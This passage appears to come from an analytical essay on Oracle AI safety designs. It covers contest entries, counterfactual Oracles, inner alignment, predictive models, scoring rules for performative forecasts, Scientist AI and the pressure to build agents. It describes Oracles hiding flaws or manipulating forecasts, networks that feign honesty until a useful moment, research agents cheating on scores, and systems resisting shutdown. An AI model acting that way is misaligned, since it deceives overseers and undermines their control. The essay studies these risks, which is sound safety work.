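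Plan criticism, which shared the low-bandwidth prize, is attractive because the Oracle can only pick from a list that people wrote. They can remove anything dangerous first, and a bad pick mostly wastes their time. But the scoring gives the Oracle little incentive to reveal a fatal flaw in the plan. Suppose the list has 200 lines of thought, and one of them exposes such a flaw. Naming that line beats all 199 possible rivals, for a reward of 1. Naming the second-best line beats 198 of them, for an expected reward of 0.995, so even a slight reason to hide the flaw could outweigh the lost reward. William_S wanted people to count the discovery of a fatal flaw as very useful, but this affects the Oracle's choice only if the reward depends on how much better its pick was than the rival.

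After the contest closed, someone suggested a richer version in which the Oracle would highlight up to three paragraphs from a huge collection of papers and posts that together came closest to identifying the flaw. If the collection has a million paragraphs, there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose three, or 57 bits, which is a lot of influence for an Oracle whose safety depends on having few choices.

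A similar entry drew a more general objection. In that entry, the Oracle picks the paragraph of a research text that most deserves attention, and researchers study it for perhaps three months and then rate their progress. The objection was that this rewards "apparent insight rather than actual insight", and the reply was that the problem would remain until people could measure actual insight. Suppose one paragraph would lead the team to an elegant but wrong theory that they would rate 9 out of 10, and another would lead them to a dull but correct discovery that they would rate 6. The Oracle would pick the first paragraph even if it had no intent to mislead, because it chooses by predicted rating.

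This objection applies less to Bug Finder, because an expert can often prove a bug is real by making the program fail. A program with a million lines and eight types of bug gives 8 million possible answers, or about 23 bits. A commenter pointed out that existing software can identify suspicious code. If it narrowed the search to 1,000 lines, the answer would need only 13 bits. The biggest weakness is that a correct answer helps an attacker as much as a defender, and Dai himself listed both uses.

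Overlooked Comment would help readers find good ideas that a forum had missed. If a comment has a score of 2 and the small panel of judges thinks it deserves 40, the Oracle earns 38. But this means the reward is largest where the panel disagrees most with the comment's other readers. Sometimes the panel will be right, but other times the Oracle will have found the comment whose flaws the panel is worst at spotting.

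Miller's Oracle keeps its ranking secret until the experts have given theirs. People could run the experiments before switching the Oracle on, if they could hide the results from it. This would help if the Oracle doubted that anyone would run them afterwards.

People see the Oracle's ten top-ranked experiments at the end, but a random draw of three from a million has only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of including any of them. The Oracle's reward therefore depends almost entirely on how it ranks the other 999,990, and it could put ten dangerous experiments at the top while losing almost no expected reward. Drawing one of the three experiments from the top ten, without telling the experts which one it is, would make the reward depend on the top ten as well. People would then have to wait for the ranking before starting the experiments.

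### Crimes, disasters and other events

Dai's "Pre-Crime 2", the other joint winner, asks a low-bandwidth Oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime somebody is committing or planning. The answer is a point on the map and a type of place, such as a basement or a browser history. Investigators search there and, if they find enough evidence, search the suspect more thoroughly. The Oracle's reward is the seriousness of the crime they uncover, and the episode then ends. Dai thought this could support a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps to prevent crimes that threaten human survival.

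Dividing the world's land into 10-metre squares and allowing 16 types of place gives a long list of about 2.4 × 10¹³ answers, or 44 bits. But each answer leads only to a search, which is less dangerous than 44 bits of persuasive text.

The larger problem is that the reward ignores the harm to innocent people. Suppose a burglary counts as 5 and a planned bombing as 1,000. A house that almost certainly contains stolen goods has an expected reward of about 5. A house with a 1 per cent chance of containing a bomb has an expected reward of 10, so the Oracle names that one. If all its answers are like this, investigators will search 99 innocent households for every bomb they find. They could subtract 20 from the reward for each fruitless search, which would reduce the expected reward for the second house to 10 − 19.8 = −9.8. But someone has to choose the penalty, and the people whose homes are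 searched would probably choose a higher one than the police would.

Investigators would also have no grounds for the first search except the Oracle's answer. The government decides what counts as a crime, so if it regarded criticism of itself as the most serious crime, the Oracle would find its critics.

In Dai's evacuation entry, the Oracle names the neighbourhoods to evacuate before the next natural disaster. At the end of the period, it receives a reward based on the costs and benefits of the evacuation. Because the Oracle can name any combination of neighbourhoods, its answer for a city with 1,000 neighbourhoods needs 1,000 bits. Asking for only one neighbourhood would reduce this to 10 bits. The reward also depends on someone's estimate of how many people would have died if they had stayed.

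Another participant proposed having a counterfactual Oracle forecast the questions on Metaculus, a website where people predict world events. The Oracle gives a probability for each question that will have an answer by a fixed date. After an erasure, a program calculates the points the Oracle's forecasts would have earned on Metaculus. This is one of the soundest entries, because other people have already written the questions and the rules for settling them, and nobody has to judge the Oracle's work.

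The forecasts are only as useful as the questions. An entrant who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, remembered a question about whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. Most forecasters thought a lasting peace was unlikely, so they gave a signing a low probability. They were wrong, because the countries signed a treaty that broke down two days later. But a correct forecast would hardly have helped anyone who wanted to know whether the fighting would end. A vaguer question, such as whether a country will be "safe", has the opposite problem, because the Oracle has to predict what people will later mean by the word.

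Dai also pointed out that any Oracle whose forecasts are scored after the event has no incentive to predict a crime or disaster that destroys its scoring system, because it would never receive the reward. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of an attack on the Oracle's computers next week, and three in four attacks would destroy them. That leaves an 80 per cent chance of no attack, a 5 per cent chance of a failed attack and a 15 per cent chance that nobody will ever score the forecast. The Oracle can be rewarded only in the first two cases, so it puts the chance of an attack at 5/85, or about 6 per cent, and predicts that any attack will fail.

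One participant suggested giving the Oracle its reward immediately, as if the attack were going to happen, and correcting the reward later if the scoring system survived. Dai thought this might work if programmers could make the Oracle care directly about its reward. But a system that learns from past episodes learns only from those it survived. He then realised that a forecast of a failed attack could serve as a warning, as long as people remembered that a successful attack might be much more likely.

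Another suggestion in the same exchange uses the blind spot to measure the danger. After an erasure, a coin toss decides whether the operators spend a little or a lot on security that week, and the Oracle has to predict which. Without any threat, it would give each a 50 per cent chance. Suppose an attack would destroy the scoring system half the time with low spending and never with high spending. High spending would then account for two-thirds of the cases in which the system survives, so the Oracle would put it at 67 per cent. The Oracle can't influence a coin toss, so the operators can use the change from 50 to 67 per cent to estimate how dangerous the week will be.

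### An agent built out of questions

Dai's "Superintelligent Agents" proposes asking a counterfactual Oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and then doing it. The committee may recommend asking the Oracle another question, so one answer can lead to a long series of others.

Suppose a city uses the method to control its flood defences. The Oracle predicts that the committee would first want to know what would happen if the city opened the north gate, so a program submits that question. The Oracle predicts that the committee would score the consequences at 6 out of 10. Repeating these steps gives predicted scores of 8 for the south gate and 7 for the pumps. The program then asks what the committee would recommend if it knew these scores. The answer is the south gate, and the program opens it.

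The committee has not met, read a forecast or made a decision. The Oracle still only answers questions, but its answers now operate machinery, and the whole system pursues the committee's goals without waiting for a command, which makes it a sovereign in Bostrom's sense. Restricting the Oracle to answering was useful because a person decided whether to act on the answers, and this entry removes that person to save time. Dai made the same comparison with cousin_it's messages from the future, in which a real human still reads the advice and can ignore it.

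The questions about consequences are also hard to score. To find out what happens if the city opens the north gate, people have to open it after an erasure. If each decision requires ten such questions and erasures happen in 1 per cent of episodes, there is a 9.6 per cent chance that the city will have to carry out at least one option just to score a forecast. The committee must therefore avoid asking about anything too dangerous to try.

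The errors add up too. If each predicted recommendation has a 99.9 per cent chance of being acceptable, the chance that 1,000 in a row are acceptable is about 37 per cent. After that many steps, the city may also be in a situation no human committee has faced, where predictions of what people would advise are probably less reliable.

Dai's "Hacking/phishing assistant" uses the same kind of question. People write a message, and the Oracle predicts what would happen if they sent it to a target. After an erasure, they send the message and train the Oracle on the target's response. Dai considered this safer than letting an AI write the messages, because people would avoid writing messages with terrible side effects. The design protects the user from the Oracle but does nothing to stop the user from harming the target.

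### From GPT-N to automated researchers

In July 2020, participants on the Alignment Forum discussed what could go wrong if they asked "GPT-N", a future language model, for one of the posts Dai had wanted to predict. They assumed it could write at least as well as a team of human experts. Their example prompt was the start of a series on how to audit the reasoning of machine learning models. Someone gave this prompt to a language model of the time, and its output soon turned to definitions of artificial intelligence.

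One worry was that GPT-N would write a very convincing argument for a false and harmful conclusion, such as that safe AI is impossible. Asking it for a counterargument is a sensible precaution if it argues equally well for both sides. Another worry was that training might produce a model that imitates human writing almost everywhere but manipulates readers when the prompt appears to come from someone trying to automate AI safety research. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal this. Researchers might also drift towards ideas that are easy to predict, because the model would make faster progress on those.

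A prompt can also lead a model to imitate careless people. Suppose that any easy design for a fusion reactor could be turned into a bomb, and that 99 per cent of the people who invent such a design realise this and keep quiet. All the articles explaining how to build the reactor then come from the careless 1 per cent, so a model that continues the words "To make a fusion reactor" will imitate them. Dai's Oracle would not have this fault, because it predicts what people will actually publish, which excludes designs they keep to themselves.

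*ASoT Thoughts on GPT-n* applies the human ceiling to such models. Even if GPT-N had learned more physics than any person knows, it would not output the extra physics, because no human author in its training data would have written it. Prompting it with the heading "A solution to the alignment problem:" would therefore never work. The argument is reasonable for a model that only imitates human writing, but later systems can also run experiments and keep whatever improves a score.

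In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it for about half an hour on one processor and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Their best methods closed between 26 per cent (sycophancy) and 96 per cent (cheating to get a reward) of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. The improvements also appeared on tests the agents had never seen.

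Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the agents' success is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can only repeat what people would have written.

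The study also has some bearing on the entries that direct attention. The agents got similar results in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. When a trial takes half an hour, it matters little which idea comes first. The choice matters more for the lines of thought William_S's entry was meant for, which take much longer to explore. Chen and colleagues propose training a forecaster to predict which long experiments will succeed. One 2019 entrant had asked for nearly the same thing, a program that would take one minute to estimate how well a machine learning system would perform after a month of training.

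The objection about apparent insight has also become easier to study. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Hidden tests help to separate such gains from real ones, but they exist only for problems that people already know how to measure. Plan criticism was meant for research that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that the results of such research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, whether people or AI systems produce them. The errors may also be related, because the agents share training data and the humans share biases, so ten studies that agree may be little better than one.

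### How the forecasting questions fared

AI systems now enter the kind of competition that the Metaculus entry described. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes four quarterly contests in 2024 and 2025 in which a team of professionals outscored a team of the best AI systems by 9 to 20 points, although chance could explain one of the results.

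The gap then narrowed quickly. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters, people with exceptional records. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and delivers a forecast in ten minutes.

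These results may overstate how well AI systems forecast compared with people. The Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and its questions cover only four months. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the Institute compared new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters had made in 2024, mostly working alone and with few chances to update them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

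Copying is a problem for anyone who wants an Oracle. Many of the test questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters can see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the results of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the market price they were given. A system that copies a good price makes good forecasts, but it would have no price to copy if someone asked which of 1,000 research projects was best.

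An Oracle would also need to answer conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. It also reports that experts still consider the systems worse than top superforecasters. Every question put to a counterfactual Oracle is conditional, because the Oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

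Conditional forecasts can mislead even when they are accurate. A forecaster may expect that the economy will probably be weak if the opposition wins the next election, but only because a weak economy helps the opposition win. The forecast is then no evidence about the effects of the opposition's policies. Erasures avoid this confusion because a random device causes them. Nothing about the economy makes an erasure more likely, so any difference between the worlds with and without one must come from people reading the answer. Armstrong's comparison of randomly drawn research projects has the same advantage. Dai's question about what would happen if the city opened a gate also has it, provided that people open the gate in response to an erasure and not the weather.

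AI safety has been especially hard to forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. This could be a run of related errors, or the usual method of starting from historical averages may work badly in a field that changes so fast. Either way, a foundation that asked today's systems which safety projects to fund would be relying on them in the field where their record is worst.

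## Whether real systems and their users would fit the designs

Armstrong and O'Rorke's designs assume that an Oracle tries only to maximise the reward its operators have written down, and that people will use it only to answer questions. Both assumptions are doubtful. A modern AI system's behaviour comes from training, so programmers cannot write a goal directly into it. People who own a capable system also have reasons to let it do more than answer questions.

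### What earns reward and what training selects

Paul Christiano objected that the arguments in *Contest* relied on incentives rather than on what training selects. They assumed an Oracle that already wanted the reward, whereas training adjusts the numbers inside a network and keeps the settings that do well on past examples. Christiano suggested assuming the ordinary method, which picks the network that made the most accurate predictions in episodes with an erasure. The reward is then a criterion for selecting networks, and networks with quite different goals may meet it.

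Suppose the operators train a wheat Oracle on 500 erased questions about small local markets, where a published forecast would have no effect on the price. Network A predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Network B gives whichever answer is most likely to prove correct, whether people read it or not. In small markets the two networks always agree, so they get the same score and the operators can't tell which one they have.

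The operators then ask about the main wheat market, where the whole grain trade will hear the answer if it is published. Network A answers "yes", which has a 70 per cent chance of being right if nobody reads it. Network B assigns a 99 per cent chance to people reading its answer. A published "no" has a 90 per cent chance of being right, compared with 80 per cent for a published "yes", so Network B answers "no".

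This is a failure of inner alignment. The operators chose the right reward, but training produced a system that pursues something slightly different. Later erasures would eventually expose network B, because an unread "no" is right only 30 per cent of the time. But if erasures happen in 1 per cent of episodes, traders will read an average of 99 answers before the first erasure. Erasures help even less against a network that has a long-term goal and forecasts honestly just to stay in use. It could wait for one question where a dishonest answer would advance that goal, and there would be only a 1 per cent chance that an erasure kept anyone from reading that answer.

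Evan Hubinger expected failures like this to be normal. In the discussion of his contest entry, he wrote that most trained systems with goals of their own would care about more than the erasure case, so anyone hoping to train a counterfactual Oracle already faced a problem. He also pointed out that a system that cares only about its own reward would look almost the same in tests as one that cares equally about the rewards of its copies. His claim about most systems is a guess, since nobody knows how to count such systems.

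Christiano accepted that ordinary training tends to settle on self-confirming forecasts, but asked why that was bad if nothing in the system was working against people. The bank run is a reasonable answer, because repeated retraining can settle on the forecast that ruins the bank even though nothing in the system is trying to ruin it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar gap between true answers and honest ones, which report what the system believes. Operators can reward true answers, but they can't reward honest ones directly because they can't see a system's beliefs. A system that learned to give true answers in training may therefore still be dishonest on different kinds of questions. This matters for Oracles because people most want to ask them about things they can't check.

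### Language models as predictors

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies these ideas to large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text. It proposes treating such a model as a predictor of what a "camera" will show, where the camera is the whole process that collects text from the internet. A prompt supplies the condition that a certain text exists, and the model predicts what would follow. Given the opening of a research project, for example, the model might predict the team's report a year later.

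Some researchers argue that inner alignment should be easier for a predictor than for other kinds of AI. Any very capable model needs a detailed picture of the world. Once it has one, the goal "predict what the camera will show" takes little extra information to specify, much less than "satisfy human preferences". If training favours simple goals, a model meant to satisfy human preferences might end up with a simpler goal and only pretend to have the intended one. This is less likely with a predictor, because its intended goal is about as simple as any other.

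Hubinger and colleagues also point out a weakness in this argument. A predictor needs some rule for what counts as its camera in unfamiliar situations, such as when nobody is collecting text any more. That rule adds complexity, and a power-seeking goal might be simpler. They are quite uncertain how models turn their knowledge into predictions, and think researchers will have to look inside the models to find out. Their case for predictors rests on arguments, without proof or measurement of how often training would produce one.

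It is also unclear whether a language model would take the influence of its own forecasts into account. None of its forecasts affected the historical text it learned from, so training doesn't push it towards either considering that influence or ignoring it. Researchers could test present models by asking for the same forecast twice, saying once that the public will read it and once that nobody will, and checking whether the answers differ in the way that self-confirming forecasts would. A clear difference would be evidence of a problem. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that there is none, because a more capable model might behave differently or recognise the test.

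The counterfactual design has a problem here too. Suppose the prompt says that people ignored the predictor's output. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer that something strange has happened, such as a hostile AI taking over. It would then predict what that AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues think it is better for people to promise in advance to ignore the output if a random number generator produces a certain result, which is essentially an erasure. But the model's predictions may still allow for a hostile AI having tampered with the generator.

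This suspicion matters more when erasures are rare, so operators who make them rarer to save useful answers also make the predictions more dangerous. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hostile AI controls the generator and always orders an erasure. If real erasures happen in 1 per cent of episodes, the AI causes only about 1 per cent of all erasures. If real erasures happen once in 10,000 episodes, it causes about half. The Oracle's forecasts describe what happens after an erasure, so half their weight would come from worlds that a hostile AI controls.

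Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about having a model make predictions on the assumption that people ignore its output. They prefer to ask about worlds without any powerful AI, such as an alternative version of the past. This limits what people can ask for, because if a prompt requests work that no human society could produce, the model will predict what an AI would write, and that AI may be hostile.

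### Scoring forecasts that people read

Another approach is to let people read every forecast and look for a scoring rule that still rewards honesty. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is public. They prove that no strictly proper scoring rule always makes such a forecast the best choice. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the honest forecast almost never gets the best expected score, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

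They also prove limits on how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth. For a yes-or-no question and squared error, the limit is

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 1/2|

Here p is the forecast, f(p) is the true chance once people have read it, and L is the most f(p) can change when p changes by one point. For the biased coin described earlier, L is 0.2 and the best-scoring forecast is about 83 per cent. The limit is 0.2 × 33.3, or about 6.7 points, which is exactly how much that forecast exaggerates.

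For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the operators like, but it penalises mistakes very unevenly. To keep the coin's error below half a percentage point, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct has to penalise a small mistake near 67 per cent about 28 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50 per cent. Keeping the error below a tenth of a point requires a ratio of about 17 million. A network trained this way would learn very little about forecasts near 50 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance, and that with three or more possible outcomes no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

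They also ran simulations of 948 randomly generated worlds with five possible outcomes each. The average error was 0.10, about what a forecaster would get by putting one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 too low. The worlds were very simple, so this figure is a poor guide to errors in a real market. The simulations also calculated the best forecast directly, without training a network. Like the proofs, they concern what a forecaster would say if it were trying to maximize its score, which is the kind of reasoning Christiano objected to.

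One remedy is the repeated retraining described earlier, which treats each forecast as if it had no effect on events. This removes the incentive to steer events but, as in the bank example, doesn't ensure a good outcome.

If a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, the cases never appear and the forecast is wrong. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) suggest giving two forecasts instead, one for the number of cases with distancing and one for the number without it. Both can be right if the forecast affects the number of cases only through the government's decision.

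They prove that a correct answer then exists, but that ordinary scoring rules generally fail to reward it. Suppose a city will build whichever of two flood barriers has the better forecast. Barrier A has an 80 per cent chance of holding and barrier B is certain to fail. If the forecaster is honest, the city builds A and the expected squared error is 0.16. If the forecaster instead forecasts a zero chance of holding for A and 10 per cent for B, the city builds B and the error is only 0.01. The city never discovers that the forecast for A was false, because it never builds A.

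One solution Boeken and colleagues offer is to base part of the score on how well the decision turns out for the city. This gives the forecaster a stake in the result, which an Oracle was supposed to lack. Hubinger and colleagues say that rewarding a predictor for good outcomes essentially means building an agent.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, keeps the forecasters indifferent by making them compete. Each forecaster's score is, in effect, its rival's error minus its own. Tricking the city into building barrier B makes forecasting easier for both, so neither gains an advantage. If the rival correctly says that B will fail, the dishonest forecaster loses by 0.01. Hudson proves that this kind of competition removes the incentive to influence the decision. In toy experiments, training forecasters to compete made them more accurate and could remove manipulation they had already learned.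 This is some evidence about what training selects, though only on a very small scale.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed building a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without goals of its own. Among other uses, it would help people develop more capable AI safely. Its designers would keep it from becoming an agent by fixing its training objective independently of its interactions with the world, or by restricting it to counterfactual questions, as in Armstrong and O'Rorke's design.

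In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation LawZero, published a safety proof about the predictor, the central part of the Scientist AI. Their plan begins with the training data. A language model trained on many sentences like "This investment is safe" learns to write more of them. The Scientist AI's data would instead record that a certain person made this claim on a certain date, and the predictor would estimate separately whether the claim was true. The predictor would then have to explain a salesman's wish to persuade people rather than imitate it.

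A separate program decides whether to release each answer. It first uses the predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause certain harms, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the risk too much. When any of several forecasts would come true if published, the choice between them affects readers' lives. The program makes that choice using criteria that people have written down and can inspect, so it isn't hidden inside the predictor.

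The main theorem is about training. It says that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The formula resembles Gurkenglas's limit of c × q on the risk from an Oracle's answers, and it is useful only if someone can show that R and C are both small.

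Bengio and colleagues argue that coordinated underestimates of harm should be rare and that nothing in training should favour them. The argument applies whether the errors come from a hidden goal or from ordinary mistakes, because both would have to produce the same pattern of underestimates. This is a good reply to the worry about inner alignment, but it doesn't cover a disaster that one modest error could cause.

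The theorem is proved from assumptions, and evidence is still needed, among other things, that C and R are small. The design is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the stage that separates claims from facts but give no finished algorithm. They also leave open whether several predictors would be safe together.

Researchers could test part of the argument by training many small predictors from different random starting points and counting how many underestimate harm in a coordinated way. If none of 1,000 did, researchers could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 0.3 per cent. That would be encouraging, but that limit is still far above one in a million, and larger predictors might behave differently.

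### The pressure to build agents

FAWS objected in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* in 2012 that even a perfectly safe Oracle doesn't stop someone else from building a dangerous agent. A later LessWrong commenter claimed that everyone who had done useful work on Oracles already accepted this. The commenter thought the world would end if several organisations had Oracles for long, so the real question was whether people could save it if they had the only Oracle for six months. Someone replied that the published papers gave a different impression, because they discussed whether an Oracle could be contained and said little about what would happen after that.

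In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that competition will push people towards agents. He quotes Holden Karnofsky's definition of a tool, which works out the best action and shows it to the user, whereas an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky found this separation reassuring because programmers can leave out the step of carrying out the action, but it also means that they can easily put that step back.

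Users may choose agents over Oracles because people are slow. Suppose an Oracle takes 30 seconds to analyse the wheat market, and a trader takes another 30 seconds to read the answer and place an order. If a new Oracle is 100 times as fast, the process still takes 30.3 seconds. An equally fast agent that places its own orders needs only 0.3 seconds, so a trader who relies on the Oracle will always be late.

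People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern gives the example of chess tournaments in which humans and programs play together. At first, strong players chose the moves and used a program to catch their blunders. Later, the programs suggested most of the moves and people picked among them. From about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, and some were as simple as clicking on the wrong square. A person who approves an Oracle's answers without being able to judge them is in much the same position.

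Gwern also argues that acting makes an AI better at answering. A system that can choose which data to collect or which experiment to run will learn more from the same effort. An agent can decline to act, so it should never do worse than a tool. As he acknowledges, this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The comparison covers only performance, and a better-performing agent may be more dangerous.

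The AI agents that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 fit this argument well. They had the advantage Gwern describes, because they could test their ideas while the human researchers they beat could not. An agent cost $4 an hour, or about $2 for each half-hour trial. Having a researcher spend five minutes approving each trial would have added $12.50, making the trial about seven times as expensive.

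But agents have also given people more reason to want something safer. Bengio and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which AI systems resisted shutdown when their objectives were incomplete. Some valuable work also doesn't require an AI to act. The mathematical results OpenAI published in August 2026 consist of arguments and formal proofs, which an Oracle could have supplied as answers.

### Byrnes's defence of Oracles

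Steven Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019), replied to Gwern that competition is a reason to study Oracles. He assumed that researchers could make an honest Oracle and asked only whether it would be worth having. He argued that whatever the safe design, someone will be tempted to build a more powerful and less safe one. For example, an agent that avoids large side effects will achieve less than one that ignores them. He concluded that people will have to agree to stop somewhere, and that it may be easiest to stop at Oracles.

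One advantage of the rule is its simplicity: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." ("AGI" means an AI with general abilities at or above human level.) An outside inspector would have some chance of checking compliance. A rule that agents must have only a small effect on the world would need a definition of "small", and companies would argue about it. When a commenter asked about an assistant like Siri that could telephone a hospital, Byrnes readily classified it as an agent.

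He also thought Oracles would be harder to misuse. A rogue employee might only have to delete a few restrictions to turn a cautious agent into a reckless one, but turning an Oracle into a reckless agent would take more work. This is doubtful if Karnofsky is right that only one step separates a tool from an agent. Byrnes admitted that there might be little or no extra work, depending on how people built the Oracle. There would probably be more for an Oracle that only forecasts prices than for one that writes detailed plans.

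Byrnes suggested that if an Oracle turned out to be too weak, people could ask it how to build a better one or a safe agent. A commenter replied that the hard part was getting an Oracle that wasn't secretly an agent. The suggestion also requires a much less restricted Oracle than Armstrong and O'Rorke's low-bandwidth design, which can't explain how to build anything in 10 bits. A counterfactual Oracle could write a long explanation, but only by predicting something that people could score after an erasure.

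Other commenters doubted that anyone would keep to the rule. A government or company that had profited from every previous upgrade would insist that the next one was still ordinary software and nowhere near general intelligence. This would be hard to disprove because there is no clear line between the two. One commenter suggested controlling computer chips instead, because only a few factories make them and large computers use a lot of electricity. The commenter also warned that this could leave a stock of unused computing power, which would make later progress more sudden.

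In 2022 Byrnes added a note saying that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking. He didn't say in the note which arguments he had abandoned. The point about a simple rule still seems the strongest, but it depends on how much people would lose by obeying the rule.

Researchers could measure that loss. They could give one AI system the same tasks twice, once with tools and once with a person carrying out its suggestions, and compare the time, cost and quality. An agreement might survive if people took twice as long with an Oracle, but it would need very strict enforcement if they took 100 times as long, as in the wheat example. Researchers could also test the inspectors by hiding network connections in some supposedly isolated computers and counting how many the inspectors found. It is much harder to test in advance whether governments would keep the agreement once one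 of them believed a rival was breaking it.
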